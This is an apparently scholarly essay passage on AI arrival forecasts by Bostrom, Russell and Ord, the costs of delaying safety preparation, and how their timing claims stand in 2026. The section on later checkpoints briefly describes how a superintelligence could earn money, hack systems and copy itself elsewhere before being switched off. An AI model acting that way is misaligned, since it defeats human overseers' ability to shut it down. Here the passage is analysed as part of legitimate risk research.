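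Ord argues in the book that the exact number matters less than critics suppose. He imagines a more sceptical reader who puts the risk from AI at one in 100. He says it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone between that figure and his own, and that either would make AI a key global priority. In the podcast he said much the same about a 2% risk.

The first half of this is easy to check. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To move from 1% to 10%, a reader needs evidence eleven times as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. People often meet evidence that strong in ordinary life. But evidence about as strong in the other direction would take a reader from 1% down to 0.1%, so the reasoning doesn't show that one in 100 is a natural place to stop. One in 100 is also well outside the factor of three in Ord's own caption.

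The one-in-two chance is the main reason the figure isn't even lower. A reader who accepts it but puts the total risk below 1% has to be more than 98% sure that people would stay in control after creating machines more intelligent than themselves. That is a lot of confidence to have in a technology that nobody had built in 2020. When Koehler suggested starting from a low probability and waiting for evidence, Ord answered that this kind of scepticism may help science filter out false claims, but that it isn't how a person should judge what is likely to happen.

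The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this way of arguing in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, though he is discussing other writers. He says defenders of strong claims about the far future often assign a claim a 1% probability without giving evidence, then argue that 1% of something enormous is still enormous. He objects that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes, and that most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default.

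This objection applies less to Ord than to the writers Thorstad quotes, because he spends a chapter section arguing for the danger before he estimates its probability. The fallback to one in 100 is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of everything they predict, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million predictions to show reliably which forecaster was better. We therefore can't use a forecaster's track record to distinguish a real one-in-100 risk from a one-in-a-million risk that has been rounded up.

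A 1% chance of losing the future seems easily enough to justify what Ord asked for. He estimated that humanity spent less than a hundredth as much on protecting itself from its own technology as on ice cream, and he proposed raising that spending at least to the ice cream level. A government deciding whether to halt AI research would need more than the 1% figure, because a halt would sacrifice far more and the difference between 1% and 10% could change the decision.

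### How much a probability commits its author

Ord's estimates are harder to test than Simon's forecast, which was proved wrong when 1985 arrived. Ord's hundred years end in 2120, probably after his death, and no single outcome could show that his one in two was mistaken. Under the usual scoring rules, a forecast of 50%, and only 50%, gets the same score whether or not the event happens. A century without catastrophe would not refute his one in ten either, since he thought that outcome the most likely, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left who was able to check the estimate. A commenter on Aird's post concluded that it was basically meaningless to call such estimates accurate or inaccurate, and suggested testing Ord on other predictions instead.

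Ord's one-in-two estimate also leaves out how the probability is spread across the century, so it doesn't give the chance of AGI in the 2020s. Taken literally, it implies a median date of 2120, which is later than Russell's eighty years and nearly sixty years after the survey date that Ord quotes. He probably didn't mean it that way, but the estimate is consistent with that reading.

Ord's probability therefore commits him to less about timing than a date would, but to more about the danger than Bostrom or Russell, neither of whom said how likely a catastrophe was. Critics could divide the one in ten into its parts, compare it with the one in 1,000 for nuclear war, and argue about whether funding should reflect the difference. The estimate also commits him to a higher one if AGI arrives this century, because the one in two chance he gave its arrival would become a certainty. His one in ten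 chance of catastrophe would then become one in five, unless he had by then found some reason to think the machines were safer than he feared.

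## Whether preparing early makes sense at any arrival date

Ord gave two reasons for starting at once: AI might come suddenly, and preparing for it might take decades. Bostrom and Russell reasoned in much the same way. Reduced to premises, the argument they share is roughly this:

1. People may one day build AI far more capable than themselves, and it could do permanent harm if they have not prepared.
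2. They need to be ready before it exists, because they may get no second chance.
3. Getting ready takes many years.
4. If they put off starting, the AI may arrive before they are ready.
5. Work done now would make them ready sooner.

The argument includes no arrival year, but the claim that AI may arrive before people are ready is still about timing. Critics have also challenged other steps. Robin Hanson doubts that anyone can do much useful work so early, and Oren Etzioni expects plenty of warning before advanced AI arrives.

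### What ten years' delay costs

Let the lead time L be the number of years from the start of preparation until it offers protection. If work starts in year s, AI finds people unprepared if it arrives before s + L. Nobody knows the arrival year T, so the start date determines only a probability:

chance of being unprepared = P(T < s + L)

Waiting another d years raises that chance by

P(s + L ≤ T < s + L + d)

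and this is the whole cost of the delay. If AI comes before s + L, even the early starters are too late. If it comes after s + L + d, the late starters are ready too.

The combined medians from Müller and Bostrom put HLMI at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Assume that the probability rises in a straight line between those points and that preparation takes twenty years. Work begun in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, offers protection from 2034, and work begun in 2024 offers it from 2044:

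P(T < 2034) = 10% + (12/18) × 40% ≈ 37%

P(T < 2044) = 50% + (4/35) × 40% ≈ 55%

A ten-year delay therefore raises the chance of being unprepared by about 18 percentage points. The chance of catastrophe rises by less. If preparation would halve a 20% chance of catastrophe, the delay adds about 1.8 percentage points to the risk, which is still 18 times the risk Ord assigned to nuclear war for the whole century.

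Someone who expects AI much later gets a different answer. Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 2% chance of arriving between 2014 and 2100 and a 98% chance of arriving in the two centuries after that, with each chance spread evenly over its period.

| Forecast | Lead time | Unprepared if work starts in 2014 | Unprepared if work starts in 2024 | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey medians | 20 years | 37% | 55% | 18 points |
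| Survey medians | 40 years | 66% | 77% | 11 points |
| Sceptic | 20 years | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| Sceptic | 100 years | 9% | 14% | 5 points |

A sceptic who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about a century loses almost nothing by waiting to prepare, unless preparation takes about that long. The argument for preparing early can also fail when HLMI is expected soon. Someone who felt sure in 2014 that HLMI would arrive within ten years had no reason to begin a twenty-year programme, because it would finish too late even if it began immediately.

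The argument for preparing early without a date doesn't hold for every arrival date. It requires a real chance that AI will arrive in the years when an early start would make a difference. This requirement is weak enough that Bostrom's "weak conclusion" from the survey met it. But someone who is confident that AI won't come before 2100, and that preparing for it takes only a few decades, can consistently reject the argument.

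These sums also treat the lead time as fixed. People who start later may have better tools and know more about the systems they have to control, so they may need less time. If waiting ten years cut the lead time from twenty years to ten, those who waited would still finish in 2034, the same year as those who started early.

### Work that loses value when people do it early

Ord considered this possibility in a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, written for the Global Priorities Project, a group with links to Bostrom's institute. He wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that another part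 of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew better what to work on.

Four other effects favour starting early. One is course setting, since correcting a wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Another is self-improvement, since a student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. A third is growth, as when early supporters recruit others or invested money earns a return. The last is serial depth, meaning that some work has to happen in stages. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

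Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, improving their skills and gathering support, and leave more of the specialised research for later. He thought it "quite plausible" that specialised research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

Ord had no data behind either figure, but the first, if correct, would make delay matter much less. Suppose the job takes twenty years at the standard of work possible from 2024 onwards, and each earlier year of work counts for a tenth of a year. Starting in 2014 instead of in 2024 then moves the finish only from 2044 to 2043. With the survey medians, the early start lowers the chance of being unprepared by about one percentage point instead of 18.

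He did allow for some specialised research early on, which he valued for what it would do for later work. It could show whether the danger was credible and give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. He also thought a movement would struggle to survive if its subject stayed abstract for too long.

The advice to build a movement first depends on the arrival date more than it seems to. Ord wrote that an extra hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. If effort compounds at 20% a year, it takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, and at 10% it takes 48. Ord inferred from the survey's medians of 2040 and 2050 that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. But half the probability falls before the median. By 2022, the survey's date for a 10% chance of arrival, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have grown to only about four hours, even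 at 20% a year. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again twelve years later, its curator asked whether people had divided their effort well in the meantime. One reader thought they had several times diverted talent and money from activities that were good at producing growth.

### Preparing for early arrival as well as late

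In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave more attention to early arrival dates. If AI comes in fifty years, many people will have had time to work on its safety, and they will probably be richer and more worried. If it comes in ten, the few people already working on safety will have done a large share of all the safety work anyone ever does. Their work therefore matters more if AI comes early, which may make up for early arrival being less likely.

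Owen Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that ("later"). He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort people put in. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then help as much as going from 100 to 200, and one extra researcher would be worth ten times as much in the smaller group. This gives

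value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how well present work fits it, and r is the total effort that people will devote to it before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. Their medians put early arrival at about a fifth as likely as later arrival, present work as 1.5 times better suited to it, and total effort on the later problem as ten times larger:

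0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of work on early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as one on later arrival. A second model used the opposite assumption about growth, that extra work now would attract proportionally more work for as long as it was needed. In that model, work aimed at later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that these results are fragile. Only five people estimated most of the quantities. With the lowest estimate of each quantity, the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and with the highest it gives about 150. He drew the more modest conclusion that neither kind of work was thousands of times better than the other, so people should probably do some of both. He suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival instead of a single plan for every date.

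Cotton-Barratt also thought people would neglect early arrival because they "hate being wrong and looking silly". Suppose AI has a 1% chance of coming soon. In 99 cases out of 100, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted them, and people looking back will think the chance was zero. But he worried that if the group preparing for early arrival grew large and sounded confident, twenty years without advanced AI could make it harder for anyone to be taken seriously about the more likely case of later arrival.

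### Hanson's objection

Hanson favored doing much less early work. In his Overcoming Bias review of *Human Compatible*, he compared Russell's warning to hearing about nuclear weapons in 1500. He wrote that people would slowly learn more about the danger and would know a lot more by ten years before it arrived. In such cases, he thought, it is usually best to "collect general resources and wait".

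Hanson also objected that Russell was asking for far more than a couple of bright researchers. If the whole field gave up fixed objectives, he thought, even a navigation program that minimises travel time would have to change. Machines would instead have to infer everyone's preferences from records of human behaviour and use them in every automated decision. He thought Russell hadn't come close to justifying such a large change when nobody knew even roughly how future AI would be organised. It might, for example, consist of many small services, none able to act on the whole world.

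In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019), Hanson imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it would have been absurd to found a field of study then, because people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

Hanson's comparisons are apt only if AI is very far away, so they assume much of what they are supposed to show. In 1500, 445 years before Hiroshima, nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. When Russell wrote, researchers already had machines that learned, and could study how those machines misread their objectives. The researchers' position was closer to Szilard's in 1933 than to anyone's in 1500. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. Bergal (2019), who had interviewed him for AI Impacts, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk.

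Hanson has another argument, though, which doesn't depend on the average date. He asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If AI could appear all at once and took two centuries on average, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year. He granted that this was high enough to justify doing something. With a twenty-year lead time, ten years' delay would then cost

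e^(−20/200) − e^(−30/200) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

But if progress is steady and a forecast of two centuries means 180 to 220 years, the same delay does no harm. The two forecasts have the same average date and differ only in their spread.

Hanson believes that progress is fairly steady. His evidence is that the best locomotives got faster without many big jumps, and that most academic citations go to papers outside the small group of most cited ones. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, an online reply, disputes the evidence from citations on the grounds that a field can make steady progress overall and still reach a particular goal without warning. Citations follow the same pattern in mathematics, yet Grigori Perelman suddenly announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, after it had stood open for about a century.

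The best reply to Hanson, which was posted online, is that people could still be too late even if progress is gradual. If building AGI takes N years and making it safe takes N + 5, watching it approach doesn't close the gap. In the reply's scenario, accidents get worse every year for a decade or two, while researchers keep proposing fixes that either fail or make the systems less useful. Researchers also choose early which kind of AI to pursue. They can fairly easily abandon a dangerous line of work that is decades from success, but they would struggle to persuade the whole world not to run a finished program that someone had put online.

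This reply still requires someone to recognise the dangerous line of work decades ahead, which Hanson doubts anyone can do. The only way to find out is for a few people to try, and he doesn't object to that. He told AI Impacts that somebody must always be asking whether it is time to start, that 100 people were probably enough to think about such problems in advance, and that even ten might be. So he and Russell disagree little about how many researchers should begin. Hanson has the stronger argument about changing the whole field, because Russell's uncertainty about the date can't show that his particular remedy is worth adopting. Russell could answer that the change would come only after research had shown how to make it, but then he would be asking only for the research now.

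Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, added that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later, when people would know more about the systems. But Ord had estimated that at ordinary rates of return, the money would take two or three decades to buy twice as much work, and money can't shorten work that has to happen in stages.

### Waiting for a signal

People who want to wait usually mean to start preparing once advanced AI looks closer. This is safe if the signs appear early enough to leave time to prepare, and if people act on them at once. To judge such a plan, we need to know how much warning the signs would give and how long preparation takes.

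Etzioni proposed some signals in a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, calling them canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The first was a machine that could formulate its own learning problems, as a teenager does when deciding to learn to drive and then practising parking. The others were self-driving cars as good as human drivers, AI doctors that could interview patients and handle complications, and an assistant such as Alexa that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When one of these appeared, he wrote, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

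He gave no figure for the warning time or for the preparation. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point rebuttal, objects that Etzioni chose his canaries because they would show that major breakthroughs were near, and that the closer they are to human-level AI, the less time they leave to prepare. It compares his plan to funding a public health agency only after a local epidemic has begun to spread.

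In the same article, Etzioni accused Bostrom and others of treating very unlikely events as inevitable because the stakes are so high. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. The objection doesn't apply to an argument based on the survey's 10% chance of arrival by 2022, though it would be a good one if the chance of early arrival were one in a billion. The rebuttal points out that people wear seatbelts against risks much smaller than 10%.

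Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the signal people were waiting for would never come. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

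Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would get people to agree it was time to act. Even a technology's inventors may not see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers first flew a powered plane, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky wrote that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and that work at the frontier always feels hard. People can also decide, once a machine has done an impressive task, that the task was easier than they had thought.

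At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He then asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60% on them, and within months one had reached about 70%.

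Yudkowsky's examples show that experts can miss a technology two or three years away, but not how often they do, since he doesn't count the cases in which they correctly predicted one. His prediction that nobody would agree on a sign that AGI was near has held up better. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory web page, people have proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as signs. AI has now done all of them, and none persuaded most people that AGI was about to arrive. In 2026, expert forecasts still differed by decades.

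He was less accurate in predicting that people wouldn't react. ChatGPT met Etzioni's conversation test less than three years after Etzioni published his article, and the surveyed researchers then moved their estimated date for HLMI thirteen years earlier. That was a strong response to a signal, though how much time remained was still uncertain.

Some researchers have tried to design better signals. In *Artificial Canaries*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a prototype method in which experts identify milestones on the way to HLMI and map how they depend on one another. Hanson suggested tracking how far machines have automated each American occupation, and setting up a system to signal when people should start building a field. Either would be better than waiting for an event that nobody has named, but people would have to set it up and agree on how to respond to its results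 well before they needed it.

### Later chances to intervene

Some critics think people could miss the warnings and still have other chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the danger of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Other writers point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, and that people could refuse to give it weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

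If the argument is right, people don't have to finish preparing before advanced AI arrives, and delay does less harm. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on the markets, break into computer systems and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows fairly directly from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it is less convincing for a system only slightly more capable than people, which might well make mistakes that people could notice.

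They think people have a better chance before anyone builds a superintelligence, but only if developers can recognise a dangerous system and cooperate to stop it. Models have shown abilities that their makers didn't predict, and methods for explaining their inner workings can give plausible but wrong answers. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues expect more commercial pressure when the stakes are higher. But the danger might also be clearer by then, so developers wouldn't necessarily refuse again.

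Their analysis shows that checkpoints need preparation too. Someone has to develop tests for dangerous abilities and negotiate an agreement on what to do when a system fails one. If that takes ten years, people who plan to rely on the checkpoint must start this work ten years before they reach it.

### Which preparations suit an unknown date

Preparation depends least on the arrival date when it requires few resources, becomes useful within a few years and stays useful if AI takes much longer. Examples include keeping a small group of researchers on the problem, tracking progress and working out who would have to agree to a pause. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who intends to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, and then publish it. This would be worth doing whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

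Training people is nearly as safe, because a researcher with general skills can change direction when the problem becomes clearer. Building a large movement or saving money depends more on having time, since either may take decades to produce most of its benefit.

The usefulness of technical work on a particular kind of AI depends on when AGI arrives as well as on how it is designed. If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble current systems, and the work will apply to it. If it takes fifty years, much of that work may be useless. Research into what people want a machine to do, or how to stop it resisting correction, is more likely to stay useful, though Hanson would say that even these questions may look different once the real systems exist.

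Not knowing the date is a much weaker reason for preparations that require large sacrifices from the start, such as rebuilding the whole field around Russell's proposal or halting AI research. If a government halted research in 2014 and the sceptic's forecast was right, people would probably go without the benefits of AI for more than a century. Before halting research, a government would need to estimate when the danger would arrive and how much a halt would reduce it.

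## Which timing statements could be tested, and how they stand in 2026

The main warnings in the three books are hard to test before advanced AI exists, and critics have often complained that nobody could ever prove such warnings wrong. But Bostrom, Russell and Ord also commented on how far away advanced AI was, and recent progress is good evidence about those comments.

### What would count against each claim

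Bostrom's central warning is that if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, people won't be able to correct it. News about arrival dates is no evidence for or against this conditional claim. It can be settled only if someone builds a superintelligence, and to refute it outright, someone would have to correct one that had the wrong goals. Weaker evidence can come earlier. The warning would look less likely to be true if developers' methods for correcting AI kept working as systems became more capable, and more likely if those methods started to fail on the most capable systems.

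Ord gave AGI a one-in-two chance of arriving within a century. No single outcome can refute that estimate, but it would be less accurate than a forecast that gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Bostrom's statement that superintelligence was "somewhat likely" this century can't be compared with other forecasts in this way because he attached no number to it.

Statements about the pace of progress, or what further progress requires, are the easiest to test. Ord wrote that AGI was "decades, not years" away. That will be false if AGI arrives in 2029. Russell wrote that superintelligence needed several major breakthroughs. That will be false if developers reach it with methods that existed when he wrote.

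### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes successfully half the time. According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

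Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, from about one hour in March 2025. At the old rate, one hour would have grown to only about seven.

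The speed of improvement is better established than the time horizons. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too.

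Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd found that superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, had underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts had. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The longest horizon in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

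This evidence doesn't show that models are equally good at work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models did badly at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made the largest gains in mathematics and programming, where they can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because it may take years to see whether it was right.

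Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had observed and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Some gap is expected, because real research tasks are messier than test tasks. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if practical use followed the same trend at METR's latest rate, it would be a year and a half behind the extrapolations. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will too.

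### The evidence behind the shortest forecasts

The most striking evidence for early arrival is that AI research itself seems to be speeding up. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their own model.

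They then moved their forecasts much earlier, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. AI of that kind is much closer to what Bostrom, Russell and Ord were discussing than the automated AI research the same team forecast for 2027.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. The AI Futures team called the assessment its biggest source of evidence, so the team's new dates depend heavily on METR's judgement of documents that few people have seen.

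Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, drew a narrower conclusion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought the findings strongly supported earlier automation of AI research but only moderately supported an intelligence explosion afterwards. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow researchers down. Bostrom made the same distinction between the time until machines reach human level and the speed of the takeoff. In 2026 there is much more evidence about when machines will reach human level than about how fast the takeoff would be.

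The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. Assuming that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the 80% chance of such agreement gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, if the medians are treated as one person's forecast. The panel had not seen METR's November findings. It was also forecasting something slightly different, since AGI had to be commercially available, fairly cheap and obvious enough for a majority to agree that it existed. But these conditions can hardly explain the whole difference between a 20% chance by 2039 and a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

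Other comparisons are less reliable. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, and in 2026 the institute's superforecasters gave it about 40% by 2047, but the two groups answered different questions. The 2022 group used a definition from Metaculus, a forecasting website. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises that definition as too strict, because it requires skill with robots, and also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The often-quoted fall in Metaculus forecasts, from about fifty years to about five, has the same weakness.

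### The statements and how they stand

| Statement | What would count against it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014: the survey's 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075 is too low | HLMI arriving soon | Open. The expert panel agrees with him, but the AI Futures team probably doesn't |
| Bostrom, 2014: at the current rate, programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade | A win much earlier or much later | Too slow. AlphaGo did it within three years |
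| Russell, 2019: superintelligence in about eighty years | Arrival within a few years, or none by 2099 | Looks late as a best guess, but safe if he meant "at some time within eighty years" |
| Russell, 2019: superintelligence needs several major breakthroughs | Superintelligence built with the methods of 2019, or after one new idea | Open. Models have gained some of the abilities he listed as missing |
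| Ord, 2020: AGI is "decades, not years" away | AGI before about 2040 | In serious doubt, including on Ord's own later forecast |
| Ord, 2020: one in two chance of AGI within a century | No single outcome | Not refuted, but Ord's own figure is now much higher |

Ord's "decades, not years" now looks the most doubtful. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038. He gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after the essay, and about a one in five chance that it would arrive within five years. He gave the same median in an interview that Robert Wiblin published in July, adding that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

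If "decades" means at least two, the phrase is true only if AGI arrives in 2040 or later. Ord's median is two years earlier, so by his own later odds the phrase is slightly more likely to be false than true, provided AGI and transformative AI arrive at about the same time. His 80% range also implies a 90% chance of arrival within a hundred years, compared with 50% in the book. Yet he recalls in the essay that even when he started writing *The Precipice*, he wasn't sure he should, because AGI might be too close.

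Even if people knew when every new model came out, they could disagree about whether the phrase had failed. Ord mentions an argument, published in Nature in February 2026, that existing AI should already count as AGI. By that standard he was wrong within six years. He uses a stricter standard himself, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below and later agree that they are above it, but they can't say exactly when they entered it.

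Russell's claim about breakthroughs has held up better than several of the examples he gave for it. In 2019 nobody knew how to make a machine plan over long periods, but models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. They also learn from books. It is less clear that they can build new concepts on top of old ones, as physicists have done, and their poor results at designing tests suggest that they still lack some kinds of research judgement. Many researchers agreed with Russell until recently. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni had polled, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before nearly all the progress that METR measured from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks.

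To test the claim properly, people would have to agree on what counts as a breakthrough. If AGI arrived in 2028, Russell could say that training models to reason by trial and error had been one of the missing breakthroughs, while a critic could call it an old method applied on a larger scale. Russell named the missing abilities in advance, which is more than most forecasters did, but he didn't say how to count the ideas that supplied them.

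Russell told Martin Ford that a machine able to read beyond kindergarten level would soon shoot past any human, and this prediction has already failed. Language models passed that level years ago and have trained on a great many books, but in late 2026 they were still worse than people at some tasks that need judgement. Reading turned out to be less decisive than Russell expected, and the path from it to superintelligence longer. Some of the missing steps may have been easier than he thought, and others harder.

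Russell's estimate of eighty years, which runs to 2099, is difficult to judge because it refers to superintelligence. The expert panel's forecast implies a median date for AGI in the later 2050s. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within thirty years, so someone who accepted both forecasts could still expect superintelligence in the 2070s or 2080s. On the AI Futures forecasts, 2099 is far too late. Russell's estimate therefore looks too cautious to most people who follow the subject closely.

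Bostrom's correction to his survey holds up better than recent headlines might suggest. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 20% chance that its members would still not agree by 2100 that AGI existed, twice the 10% that Bostrom thought too low even for that year. Ord's range puts 10% on dates after 2126. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures team had left only about 10% for dates after 2050, even before the team moved its forecasts earlier. Early arrival would favor Kokotajlo's distribution over Bostrom's, but Bostrom never said it was impossible.

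Bostrom's remark about Go was much easier to prove wrong. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, who was ranked first, in May 2017. Bostrom had only extrapolated the existing rate of improvement, one rank a year, and a new method brought faster progress. He was wrong by a small number of years, but he underestimated the speed of progress even on a question where he could see the steps ahead.

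The dates in some older forecasts have also passed. None of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence by March 2026, and they were right. The 2012–13 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and the 2016 survey gave it a 10% chance by 2025. It had not arrived by either date. If the forecasts are sound, that should happen nine times in ten.

### Why broad forecasts are hard to discredit

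Suppose two forecasters in 2019 both think AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived yet. One has a median 80 years away, which is Russell's figure read as a median. The other has a median 21 years away, in 2040, like Müller and Bostrom's respondents. If m is the median wait, the probability density of arrival after t years is

f(t) = (ln 2 / m) × 2^(−t/m)

Suppose AGI then arrives in 2030, after 11 years. The first forecaster had given that year a probability of about 0.8%, and the second about 2.3%. The ratio between them is

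(80/21) × 2^(11/80 − 11/21) ≈ 2.9

So the event is only 2.9 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now put about 74% on the second being the better one and 26% on the first. This shift is small, given that the first forecaster's median was 69 years too late. It would have been only a little larger if the event had happened the day after the forecasts, because the ratio can never exceed 80/21, or about 3.8.

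Waiting is even less informative. By December 2026, seven years without AGI favour the forecaster with the later median by only about 1.2 to 1. The ratio would not reach 2.9 to 1 until 2063, after 44 years without AGI. Both forecasters spread their probability over so many years that neither gives much to any particular one.

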